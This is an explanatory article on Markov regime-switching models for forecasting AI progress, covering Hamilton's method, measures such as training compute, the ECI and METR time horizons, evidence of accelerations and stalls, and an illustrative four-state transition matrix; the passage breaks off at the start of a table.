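# Markov regime-switching models of AI progress: normal scaling, stalls, disruptions and recoveries

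## What a regime-switching model is and why AI forecasts might use one

A Markov regime-switching model is a statistical model of a quantity whose growth switches between a few regimes, or states. Each regime has its own average growth rate, and each possible move between regimes has its own probability. The analyst never observes the regime and has to infer it from the growth figures. James Hamilton introduced the standard form of the model in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989) and used it to separate recessions from expansions in the United States. Economists have since applied it to banking crises, currency crises and changes of government policy.

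An AI version would replace expansion and recession with regimes such as normal scaling, in which progress continues at its usual recent rate, and a stall, in which growth slows for a while because a method no longer yields much improvement. A chip shortage, a war or a halt to training could cause a third regime, a disruption, in which growth is near or below zero.

### The measures of progress

Training compute is the total computation that developers use to build a model. For the most advanced models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

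The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates capability on one scale across benchmarks. A common scale lets researchers estimate how fast capability rises when the training budget stays the same. The paper's median estimate is about 0.4 units a year on its own scale.

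The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

### What a single trend leaves out

Forecasters usually estimate one growth rate from such series and extend it. The method has a fair record, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a related case where extrapolation did reasonably well. But a trend line has one slope, plus an error term for short deviations around it. A past two-year stall would lower the estimated slope slightly, but the forecast cannot include a future one, because the line cannot run at a different rate for a time and then return to the original rate.

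The choice of slope already moves AI forecasts by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI systems will take over coding, and then the rest of AI research, at an AI company. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind it, replaces its preferred curve with a plain exponential trend in the time horizon, full automation of coding arrives in 2034. With the faster recent pace, a doubling about every four months, it arrives in 2030. He leans towards thinking the faster pace is temporary, because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in 2024 and cannot keep expanding it at the same speed once it takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, growth should fall back towards its long-run average.

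A regime-switching model keeps both rates and assigns each a probability that changes as new data come in, whereas a forecaster with a single trend has to pick one. That would be useful because AI forecasts can change quickly. Three months after publishing its model, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a different reason to distrust a single slope. The paper splits progress into two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers have since trained into it, and attributes much of the recent gain to reasoning. New technologies tend to improve very fast when they first appear. The exponential trend looked steady while one technology was taking over from the other, but it ends if no further breakthrough follows.

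### Why a shift needs a probability

Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, argues for treating changes of regime as random. Suppose a series fluctuates around one average level up to some date and around another level afterwards. An analyst can correct the model's forecasts by changing one constant at that date. But the corrected model implies that the change was certain from the start, so that somebody who knew the model could have named the date years ahead. In fact, some imperfectly predictable force produced the shift, so a complete model has to include a probability law for the change.

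*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2014) points out a practical problem with entering past breaks in a model as fixed dates, which is that the model then has no rule for when another break might happen. Its forecasts therefore assume that there will be no more breaks, even though it already includes several.

This argument shows that shifts need probabilities, but it leaves open whether old regimes return. The same framework can represent a permanent shift if the analyst sets the chance of leaving the second regime to zero. Hamilton thinks a positive chance is often the more natural assumption, and for recessions and financial crises he can point to a long record of episodes that ended. Whether AI progress has any such record has to be checked in the data.

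### The two-state model

The simplest version has two equations. Let yₜ be growth in period t, for example the change in the logarithm of training compute over a quarter. Let sₜ be the regime in that period, equal to 1 for normal scaling and 2 for a stall. Growth is then the mean of the current regime plus noise:

yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two mean growth rates, and εₜ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The regime follows a two-state Markov chain, which means that the chance of the next regime depends only on the present one:

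Pr(sₜ = j, given sₜ₋₁ = i) = pᵢⱼ

The model has five unknowns: m₁, m₂, σ and the two staying probabilities, p₁₁ and p₂₂. The probabilities of leaving follow from these, since p₁₂ = 1 − p₁₁ and p₂₁ = 1 − p₂₂. A transition matrix collects the four probabilities, with one row for each current regime. (Hamilton's 2014 survey swaps the rows and columns.) The values below are invented, for a model with quarterly periods.

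| | Normal scaling next quarter | Stall next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scaling now | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stall now | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row sums to one. A regime with staying probability p lasts exactly n periods if it continues n − 1 times and then ends, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). Its average duration is therefore 1/(1 − p), which gives 1/0.05 = 20 quarters for normal scaling and 1/0.20 = 5 quarters for a stall. Actual durations vary widely. One stall in five ends after a single quarter, and about one in nine lasts longer than ten.

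The long-run share of time in each regime comes from a balance of flows. Over a long stretch, moves out of normal scaling must be about as frequent as moves back into it, so that

share of regime 1 = (1 − p₂₂) / [(1 − p₁₁) + (1 − p₂₂)]

With the numbers in the table this is 0.20/0.25, or 80% of the time in normal scaling and 20% in a stall.

Persistence, written λ, is the sum of the two staying probabilities minus one, here 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. It measures how slowly the current regime becomes less useful for predicting future ones. If this quarter is known to be one of normal scaling, the chance of normal scaling is 95% next quarter and 91.25% the quarter after. The excess over the long-run 80% is multiplied by 0.75 each quarter, falling from 20 points to 15 to 11.25, until the starting regime has almost no effect on the forecast.

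Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year in normal scaling and about 1.6-fold a year in a stall, and that 80% of quarters are normal and 20% are stalls. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the two growth rates are roughly 0.175 and 0.05 a quarter. The long-run average is 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15 a quarter, or about fourfold a year. Over four years, compute grows roughly 630-fold at the normal rate and 250-fold at the long-run average. A forecaster who extrapolates from normal periods alone will therefore overshoot by a factor of about 2.5 on a typical path, even if their estimate of the normal rate is correct.

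The chance of leaving a regime doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted. A stall in its tenth quarter has the same 20% chance of ending as a stall in its first, which is doubtful for something like a chip shortage that ends when new factories open. Some versions let the transition probabilities depend on other observed variables. But Hamilton cautions in his 2005 article that most series contain too few changes of regime to estimate many extra parameters, and he regards constant transition probabilities as the natural place to start.

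### Hamilton's results for US output

The 1989 study used quarterly growth in real US gross national product (GNP), the inflation-adjusted output of the country's residents, from 1951 to 1984. EViews' *User's Guide* supplies the data with a replication of the study. Hamilton extended the simple model by letting deviations from the regime mean in the previous four quarters carry over into the present one.

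*A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (Boldin, 1996) quotes the original estimates. Output grew by 1.1643% a quarter in expansions and shrank by 0.3577% a quarter in recessions, or about +4.7% and −1.4% at annual rates. The staying probabilities were 0.9049 for expansions and 0.7550 for recessions. By the formulas above, expansions last 10.5 quarters on average and recessions 4.1, the economy spends about 28% of its time in recession, and λ is 0.66.

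Hamilton gave his model no recession dates, but the EViews replication finds that the estimated probabilities of the low-growth regime match well with the recessions identified by other means by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US business cycles. This agreement did much to make the model credible. A comparable check for AI would need an independent record of periods of slow and fast progress.

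Hamilton also estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers GNP by 3%. A rough calculation from his estimates, without the carry-over terms, gives a similar figure. It compares two economies with equal output today, one certainly in expansion and one certainly in recession. Mean growth in the two regimes differs by 1.52 points a quarter. Next quarter the expected gap in growth is λ times 1.52, the quarter after it is λ² times 1.52, and so on. With λ at 0.66, the gaps add up to 1.52 × 0.66/0.34, just under 3%. The loss is permanent because growth after a recession returns to the expansion rate and no higher. This is partly due to the model's set-up, since two regimes leave no room for a burst of catch-up growth. An AI model meant to allow for catch-up after a disruption needs another state.

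The estimates are less precise than their four decimal places suggest. *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example from the widely used statistics library statsmodels, reproduces the 1989 results from 131 quarterly observations and adds margins of error. The 95% interval for the probability that a recession continues into the next quarter runs from 0.565 to 0.944, which corresponds to an expected length of 2.3 to almost 18 quarters. The interval for growth in recessions includes zero.

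Boldin found a more serious weakness when he ran the same model on revised GNP figures. Hamilton's parameter values were still at a local peak of the likelihood, which measures how well parameters fit the data. But two other peaks were higher, and neither matched the usual division into recessions and expansions. At the highest peak, the low-growth regime never lasted more than one quarter. When Boldin extended the sample by only two years, to 1986, Hamilton's peak disappeared.

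The two-regime description has held up better than the specific estimates. In his 2014 survey, Hamilton dropped the carry-over terms and fitted the simple model above to US output growth, again without using recession dates. His estimates were close to the values implied by the NBER's dates, which are annual growth of 4.5% in expansions and a 95% chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter. Even with decades of quarterly data and several recessions, the results depended on the vintage of the data and the exact specification, so we should not expect a short AI series to give more stable estimates.

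### What current takeoff models assume about interruptions

Takeoff models simulate how fast AI progress speeds up once AI systems do AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the standard approach as a growth model in the style of the economist Charles Jones, in which research effort produces technical progress. The paper includes AI Futures Project's work in this group. Growth in such a model follows a single path, along which it can speed up or slow down as the inputs change.

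The *AI Futures Model* lists three reasons why the time horizon could depart from its straight-line trend. Growth in compute, labour and data may slow as companies run into limits on chips, investment, hiring and energy. Automation may speed research up. Each doubling of the time horizon may also be easier than the last. All three are lasting tendencies rather than temporary spells that can recur. The spread in the forecast comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with different parameter settings. Pessimistic settings make a run slow, but the published description gives no mechanism for progress to stop partway through a run and later resume.

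The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand to account for some of what it omits. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, which suggests that he finds the model's range too narrow on the late side. Kokotajlo asks in passing whether new paradigms should enter as a yearly percentage chance of a change in slope. A regime-switching model would include that chance and also a chance of changing back.

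Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes even steadier inputs. Installed compute doubles every six months without interruption, and a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months. The model includes pauses, but governments choose them, and compute keeps growing throughout. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. He asks how long two rival countries can sustain an agreement to pause. Steady compute growth is central to that question because it shortens the time in which one side could answer a secret advance by the other. The assumption is less suitable for a forecast that has to allow for a chip shortage or a war, in which compute itself would stop growing.

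*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) comes closest to a model with a slow regime. It assumes that algorithms improve through experiments that need compute, and concludes that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. The forecast assumes there is no software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without extra hardware. If this proportionality holds, a switching model could carry a stall in compute over in full to the time horizon. However, the paper's slowdown follows a single path, taken from OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending up to 2030, and the paper does not model the probability of the slowdown starting or ending.

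A brief search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published model of Hamilton's type for AI progress. A forecaster who wants transition probabilities therefore has to estimate them from data.

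## Choosing a measure of AI progress and finding its fast and slow periods

A regime-switching model needs growth figures at equal intervals over a span long enough to include both fast and slow periods. Training compute has the longest record, but it measures an input to AI progress. The ECI and the time horizon measure capability more directly, but their records are short and each contains only one clear change of pace.

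### Three series compared

Researchers have estimated the training compute of AI systems going back to the 1950s, though the estimates for recent models are rough because leading companies seldom publish details of their training runs. Compute grows by multiplication, so it is natural to model the quarterly change in its logarithm. A slow period in this series means that developers are enlarging their training runs more slowly, because they lack chips or money or expect too little benefit. Capability can still rise during such a period if algorithms improve.

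The ECI measures capability in points, on a scale that Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. An analyst can model changes in points without taking logarithms. In a slow period, new models answer few benchmark questions that earlier models could not.

The time horizon doubles at a fairly regular pace, so it also needs a logarithm. METR's data start with GPT-2 in February 2019, but up to November 2025 they include only 15 record-setting models, the ones that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses. In a slow period, the tasks models can complete stop getting longer, but whether such a period appears can depend on the success rate the analyst picks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours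 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, the highest it had recorded. At an 80% success rate the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so an analyst using that threshold would see a stall instead of rapid progress.

| | Training compute | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record begins | 1950s | Around 2022 | 2019 |
| Growth per quarter | Change in the logarithm | Change in points | Change in the logarithm, or number of doublings |
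| Main source of error | Unpublished training details | Choice of benchmarks; wide margins for older models | Few long tasks |
| A slow period means | Training runs grow slowly | Benchmark results barely improve | The longest feasible tasks stop getting longer |
| Candidate change of pace | About 2010 | April 2024 | October 2024 |

### The slow and fast eras of compute

The largest change of pace is in training compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute used to train 123 notable systems. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's Law. After the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, it doubled roughly every six months. Compute therefore grew about 1.5-fold a year in the slow era and fourfold in the fast one, or by 0.045 and 0.15 a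 quarter on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

Flat training budgets are a plausible explanation for the slow rate, because compute then grows only as fast as chips improve. Compute might therefore keep growing even if spending froze in the future. The invented stall in the two-state example above, at 1.6-fold a year, happens to be close to the pace before 2010.

The 2022 paper also proposed a third era. From late 2015, companies trained some systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than was usual, and compute for these large systems doubled only about every ten months. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, revised this in 2024 with a bigger database, estimating that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth was similar among the largest models, so the slower trend had mostly disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about any regime that depends on a few dozen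 systems.

The change around 2010 still appears after these revisions, but it is the only switch from slow to fast growth in about seventy years, and growth has not switched back. The compute record can therefore provide two growth rates for a switching model, but hardly any information on how often growth switches between them.

### The acceleration of 2024

Capability growth also sped up, but much more recently. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning.

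The dates fit this explanation only loosely. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the ECI's estimated change. The gap may exist because o1-preview and its successors raised scores suddenly. When the fitted trend is two line segments that have to meet, a jump in autumn can make the estimated bend fall in spring.

How much the time horizon's growth has sped up is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months with growth of about tenfold a year in the revised test suite of January 2026. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, almost twice the old rate rather than 40% above it. METR had suggested earlier that the pace might have picked up in 2024, but based this on only six data points. The revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so part of the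 gap between 40% and almost 100% may come from the choice of tasks.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Visual inspection of so few points can easily mislead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares how well different curves, fitted to earlier models, predict the scores of later ones. It applies the test to four measures:

- the ECI, with a result for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022
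- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the revised test suite
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

For the mathematics index, Epoch AI uses a two-parameter logistic model from item response theory, the method that exam designers use to compare candidates who sat different tests. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

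σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The WeirdML index uses a variant that allows for guessing and for questions on which even the best models have a ceiling.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. The first kept only models that beat every earlier release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third carried the best score so far forward to each day, and the fourth drew a straight line between consecutive records.

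The eight candidate curves are ordered from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
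| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The comparison uses expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the data. The other series start between January 2024 (the time horizon) and January 2025 (WeirdML). The main score is the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI chose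 the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between making a meaningful forecast and working with a short record.

In a small sample, one curve can rank first by luck. Epoch AI therefore repeated the ranking after dropping single observations or, in the daily series, blocks of 10% of the data. It counted a curve among the best performers if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI does not claim that this rough stability check is a formal statistical test.

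Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split was the best curve across the three, with reasoning models starting a step above the others and their scores then rising two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several of the curves with rising growth did about equally well, so the study cannot give a precise current rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This may be why its scores did not speed up. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning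 is easiest to apply. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

The study gives good evidence that a single straight line fits the period since 2023 poorly, but weaker evidence for regimes. Epoch AI defined the reasoning split in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to be important, and cross-validation cannot correct for that hindsight. The split also groups AI models by type, whereas a regime-switching model groups periods of time. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models stayed on the market after September 2024, while the frontier moved from the slower line to the faster one.

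The jump between the two lines also affects the estimate of the fast regime's mean. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best ECI score rose by 26.7 points in 1.6 years, or 16.6 a year. If 5 of those points were a one-off gain from the arrival of reasoning models, the continuing rate would be 13.5 a year, and an analyst who ignored the jump would overstate future growth by about 3 points a year.

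### The case for a slowdown

Only two of Epoch AI's curves, the reasoning split and the piecewise line, could have registered a slowdown, and none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani tested that possibility in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons:

h(t) = γσ(δ₁t + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, t the release date and γ the ceiling that the curve approaches. They estimated that the curve had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

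They also fitted their two-technology model, which has one sigmoid for base models and another for reasoning. The fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They present all this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they accept is also plausible.

The better fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The errors come from the same 15 models used to estimate the curves, so they do not measure how well the curves forecast. The simple sigmoid was also chosen to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the horizon's logarithm. A 10% miss on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which is longer than GPT-4's horizon. The fit therefore depends heavily on the few most recent models, and the comparison of errors favours the sigmoid.

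We can test the June 2025 inflection date against later measurements. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so after June 2025 the horizon could at most double. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. For the ceiling to be that high, the curve must have reached at least six hours in June 2025. But the highest horizon METR had recorded by the end of that November was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the data used to fit the curve.

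The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but it would have to be far too high for the original curve to be right. METR also estimated a time horizon of more than six and a half hours for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. A sigmoid is a poor match for the record in logarithms. Its proportional growth rate, δ₁(1 − σ), falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point, whereas the time horizon grew faster after 2024 than before.

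These results count against the June 2025 inflection but not against the general idea. The two-technology version puts the inflection for reasoning in June 2026, after the release of Opus 4.6, so a 12-hour horizon in February does not contradict it. That version would also produce a slow regime whenever one technique matured before its successor appeared. The data so far contain one transition between techniques, from base models to reasoning, with no clear gap between them.

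### Problems of measurement

A series that tracks only record scores can show a false slow period if one record is overestimated. The ECI record rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 for GPT-4 a year later, then by only 0.8 points in almost twelve months, until Claude 3 Opus. This apparent stall could be due to an overestimate of GPT-4's score. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and the June 2023 version scored 121.9. If 121.9 were also the right figure for March, the record would have risen by 3.2 points in the first year and 4.7 in the second, with no stall.

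Records are prone to this error because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set one. The next models then have to beat an inflated score, so growth appears to pause. Records also cannot fall, so a disruption that pushed capability or compute below its earlier level would appear as a period of zero growth. Measuring negative growth requires a different series, such as total compute in use.

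The main numbered releases avoid part of this problem but are noisier. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, at six and a half hours, little more than half of Opus 4.6's. A plot of only OpenAI's models would show no gain between December and February.

Irregular release dates cause a related problem. Suppose the record stays flat for two quarters and then rises by 12 points in the third. Carrying the last record forward gives quarterly growth of 0, 0 and 12, which looks like a stall followed by a burst. Drawing a straight line between the records gives 4, 4 and 4. Interpolation makes neighbouring quarters more alike and so tends to exaggerate persistence. It also uses the next record before anyone could have known it, so an estimate of the current regime should not use interpolated values.

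Test suites run out of difficult tasks as models improve. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that 12 hours is close to the maximum METR can measure, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. If the measured horizon stops rising there, the cause might be the test suite rather than the models. The estimates also become less precise near the ceiling. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder. The simple two-state model assumes that errors are the same size throughout, so it could misclassify a noisier period as a change of regime.

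The ECI avoids a fixed ceiling by adding harder benchmarks, but the size of a point is arbitrary. In the logistic model above, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given question by equal factors. But a step from 120 to 130 may not require as much research, or have as much practical effect, as one from 150 to 160. Changing the two reference scores would multiply every growth rate by the same factor, so the ratio of 15 to 8 would stay the same. But a different response model or set of benchmarks could stretch one part of the scale more than another, which could change the ratio.

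Combining companies can also produce an apparent acceleration, because the faster-growing ones become a larger share of the total. Figures collected in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show that revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Within that total, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

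If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A frontier index can similarly speed up when a faster-improving developer overtakes the leader.

The ECI is the most practical measure for the quarterly examples that follow. The time horizon's test suite reached its limits in early 2026, and compute may not reflect changes in capability that come from better methods. However, the ECI's early scores need wide margins of error, and compute is still better for studying a chip shortage or a halt to training.

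### Evidence of a faster regime at Anthropic

METR has since found signs of another acceleration, which it reported on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data on training and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

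The blogger thezvi quotes the main estimates of the recent speedup in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

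The comparison period starts within a month of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. METR is therefore comparing the past year with the post-2024 pace, and a ratio of 1.9 would mean that progress had sped up again, to a third rate, after the change that reasoning models brought.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that estimates of that rate range from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on analysis choices. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's actual acceleration would be smaller than its scores suggest.

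A one-off jump is a serious alternative to a faster trend. Zvi (thezvi) accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, and otherwise unchanged growth. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists only three internal models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Three closely spaced models are a small sample for telling a faster trend from a second jump, and the public cannot test them.

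Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reasons for caution from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to a more typical pace.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, a model of compute alone would have missed the change. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Better models could speed up research further, so the growth rate might keep rising instead of settling at a new constant level. A regime with a fixed mean cannot reproduce that pattern. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress over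 the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The assessment suggests that Anthropic has probably entered a faster regime than the post-2024 one, at least for tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, but it does not establish this for the whole field. If the ECI frontier had been rising at 15 points a year, METR's ratio for all developers would imply about 21 points a year, and Anthropic's ratio about 28. A forecaster could include a third growth rate in that range, but should give substantial weight to the frontier still being on its post-2024 trend.

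## Defining the normal, stalled, disrupted and post-recovery states

A two-state model has only one slow regime, so it cannot distinguish between interruptions to AI progress that differ in cause, depth and aftermath. When a training method stops yielding much improvement, progress may be slow for years, until researchers find a better method. A chip shortage or a halt to training can stop progress within weeks, but the methods still work once the interruption ends, and developers may catch up.

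A model can have four regimes: normal scaling, stall, disruption and post-recovery. Unlike a stall, a disruption has an external cause. The post-recovery regime follows a disruption and has its own growth rate, which can be higher than normal (catch-up), the same, or lower (scarring).

### The price of extra states

A model with k states and one common error size has k² + 1 parameters: k mean growth rates, k(k − 1) free transition probabilities and one standard deviation. That is 5 parameters for two states, 10 for three and 17 for four. The ECI has provided only about 18 quarterly growth figures since March 2022, which is too few to estimate 17 parameters.

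Ruling out some transitions reduces the number of parameters. Suppose that a disruption always leads to post-recovery, that post-recovery follows only a disruption, and that post-recovery never leads directly to a stall. Five of the twelve transition probabilities are then zero, and the model as a whole has 12 parameters left. Fixing growth in a disruption at zero leaves 11. This is still too many to estimate from the data, so most values have to come from judgement or the history of other technologies.

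Economists have faced the same problem with US output. Boldin got more stable results from three regimes than from two, but only by restricting the moves between them. In his model, recession leads to rapid recovery, recovery to normal growth, and normal growth back to recession, and each regime lasts at least two quarters. For 1952 to 1994, he estimated quarterly growth of −0.48% in recession, 1.70% in recovery and 0.66% in normal times. These rates stayed fairly similar when he changed the sample period. He also had to restrict how the normal regime ends. Another set of parameters fitted the data better, but with implausibly small errors in some regimes.

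Other evidence also supports a separate recovery phase. Diebold and Rudebusch (1994), in *Measuring Business Cycles*, cite work by Daniel Sichel, who found a third state at the start of expansions, when output grows much faster than is usual for an expansion.

### A four-state matrix

The matrix below is for quarterly growth in the best ECI score. All its values are illustrative, though normal growth of 4 points a quarter, or 16 a year, is close to the recent trend.

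| Regime now | Normal next | Stalled next | Disrupted next | Post-recovery next | Growth, points a quarter | Average length, quarters | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 4 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Stalled | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 19% |
| Disrupted | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Post-recovery | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 7% |

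As before, each regime's average length follows from its staying probability. The long-run shares come from setting the flow into each regime equal to the flow out of it. N, S, D and R are the long-run shares of normal, stalled, disrupted and post-recovery quarters.

- Stalled: 0.15S = 0.04N, so S is 0.267N.
- Post-recovery: 0.25R = 0.40D, so R is 1.6D.
- Disrupted: 0.40D = 0.02N + 0.01S + 0.01R, so D is 0.059N and R is 0.094N.

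The four shares add up to 1.42N and must sum to one, so N is 1/1.42, or about 70%, which determines the other three. A new disruption begins about once every 15 years on average, and a new stall about once every nine. If progress starts in the normal regime, there is a 72% chance that the next 18 quarters contain no disruption. We could therefore learn little about disruptions from the short ECI record, even if the matrix were right.

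Average growth is 3.31 points a quarter, or 13.2 a year, against 16 a year in normal scaling. Stalls account for nearly all of the difference, subtracting 0.66 points a quarter, while disruptions subtract 0.17 and catch-up adds back 0.13. An average stall reduces progress by 23 points compared with normal scaling, because it lasts much longer than a disruption and the model assumes no catch-up follows. That assumption is open to question, since the chips and ideas researchers accumulate during a stall may produce gains all at once when a new method arrives.

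A forecaster who only needs average growth could therefore omit the disrupted and post-recovery states with little loss of accuracy. These states matter much more when progress has just stopped. If this quarter is a stall, the matrix implies average growth of 6.1 points over the next four quarters. If it is a disruption, the matrix implies 14.6 points, about the same as from normal scaling, so mistaking a stall for a disruption would more than double the forecast for the coming year.

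### The lasting loss from a disruption

An average disruption lasts 2.5 quarters. The ECI would otherwise have risen by 4 points a quarter, so it ends up 10 points lower than it would have been. The post-recovery regime lasts four quarters on average, and in it the ECI rises by 2 points a quarter more than under normal scaling, regaining 8 of the 10 points. The table shows how the result changes with growth after the disruption.

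| Post-recovery growth, points a quarter | Gain or loss during post-recovery | Lasting loss | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
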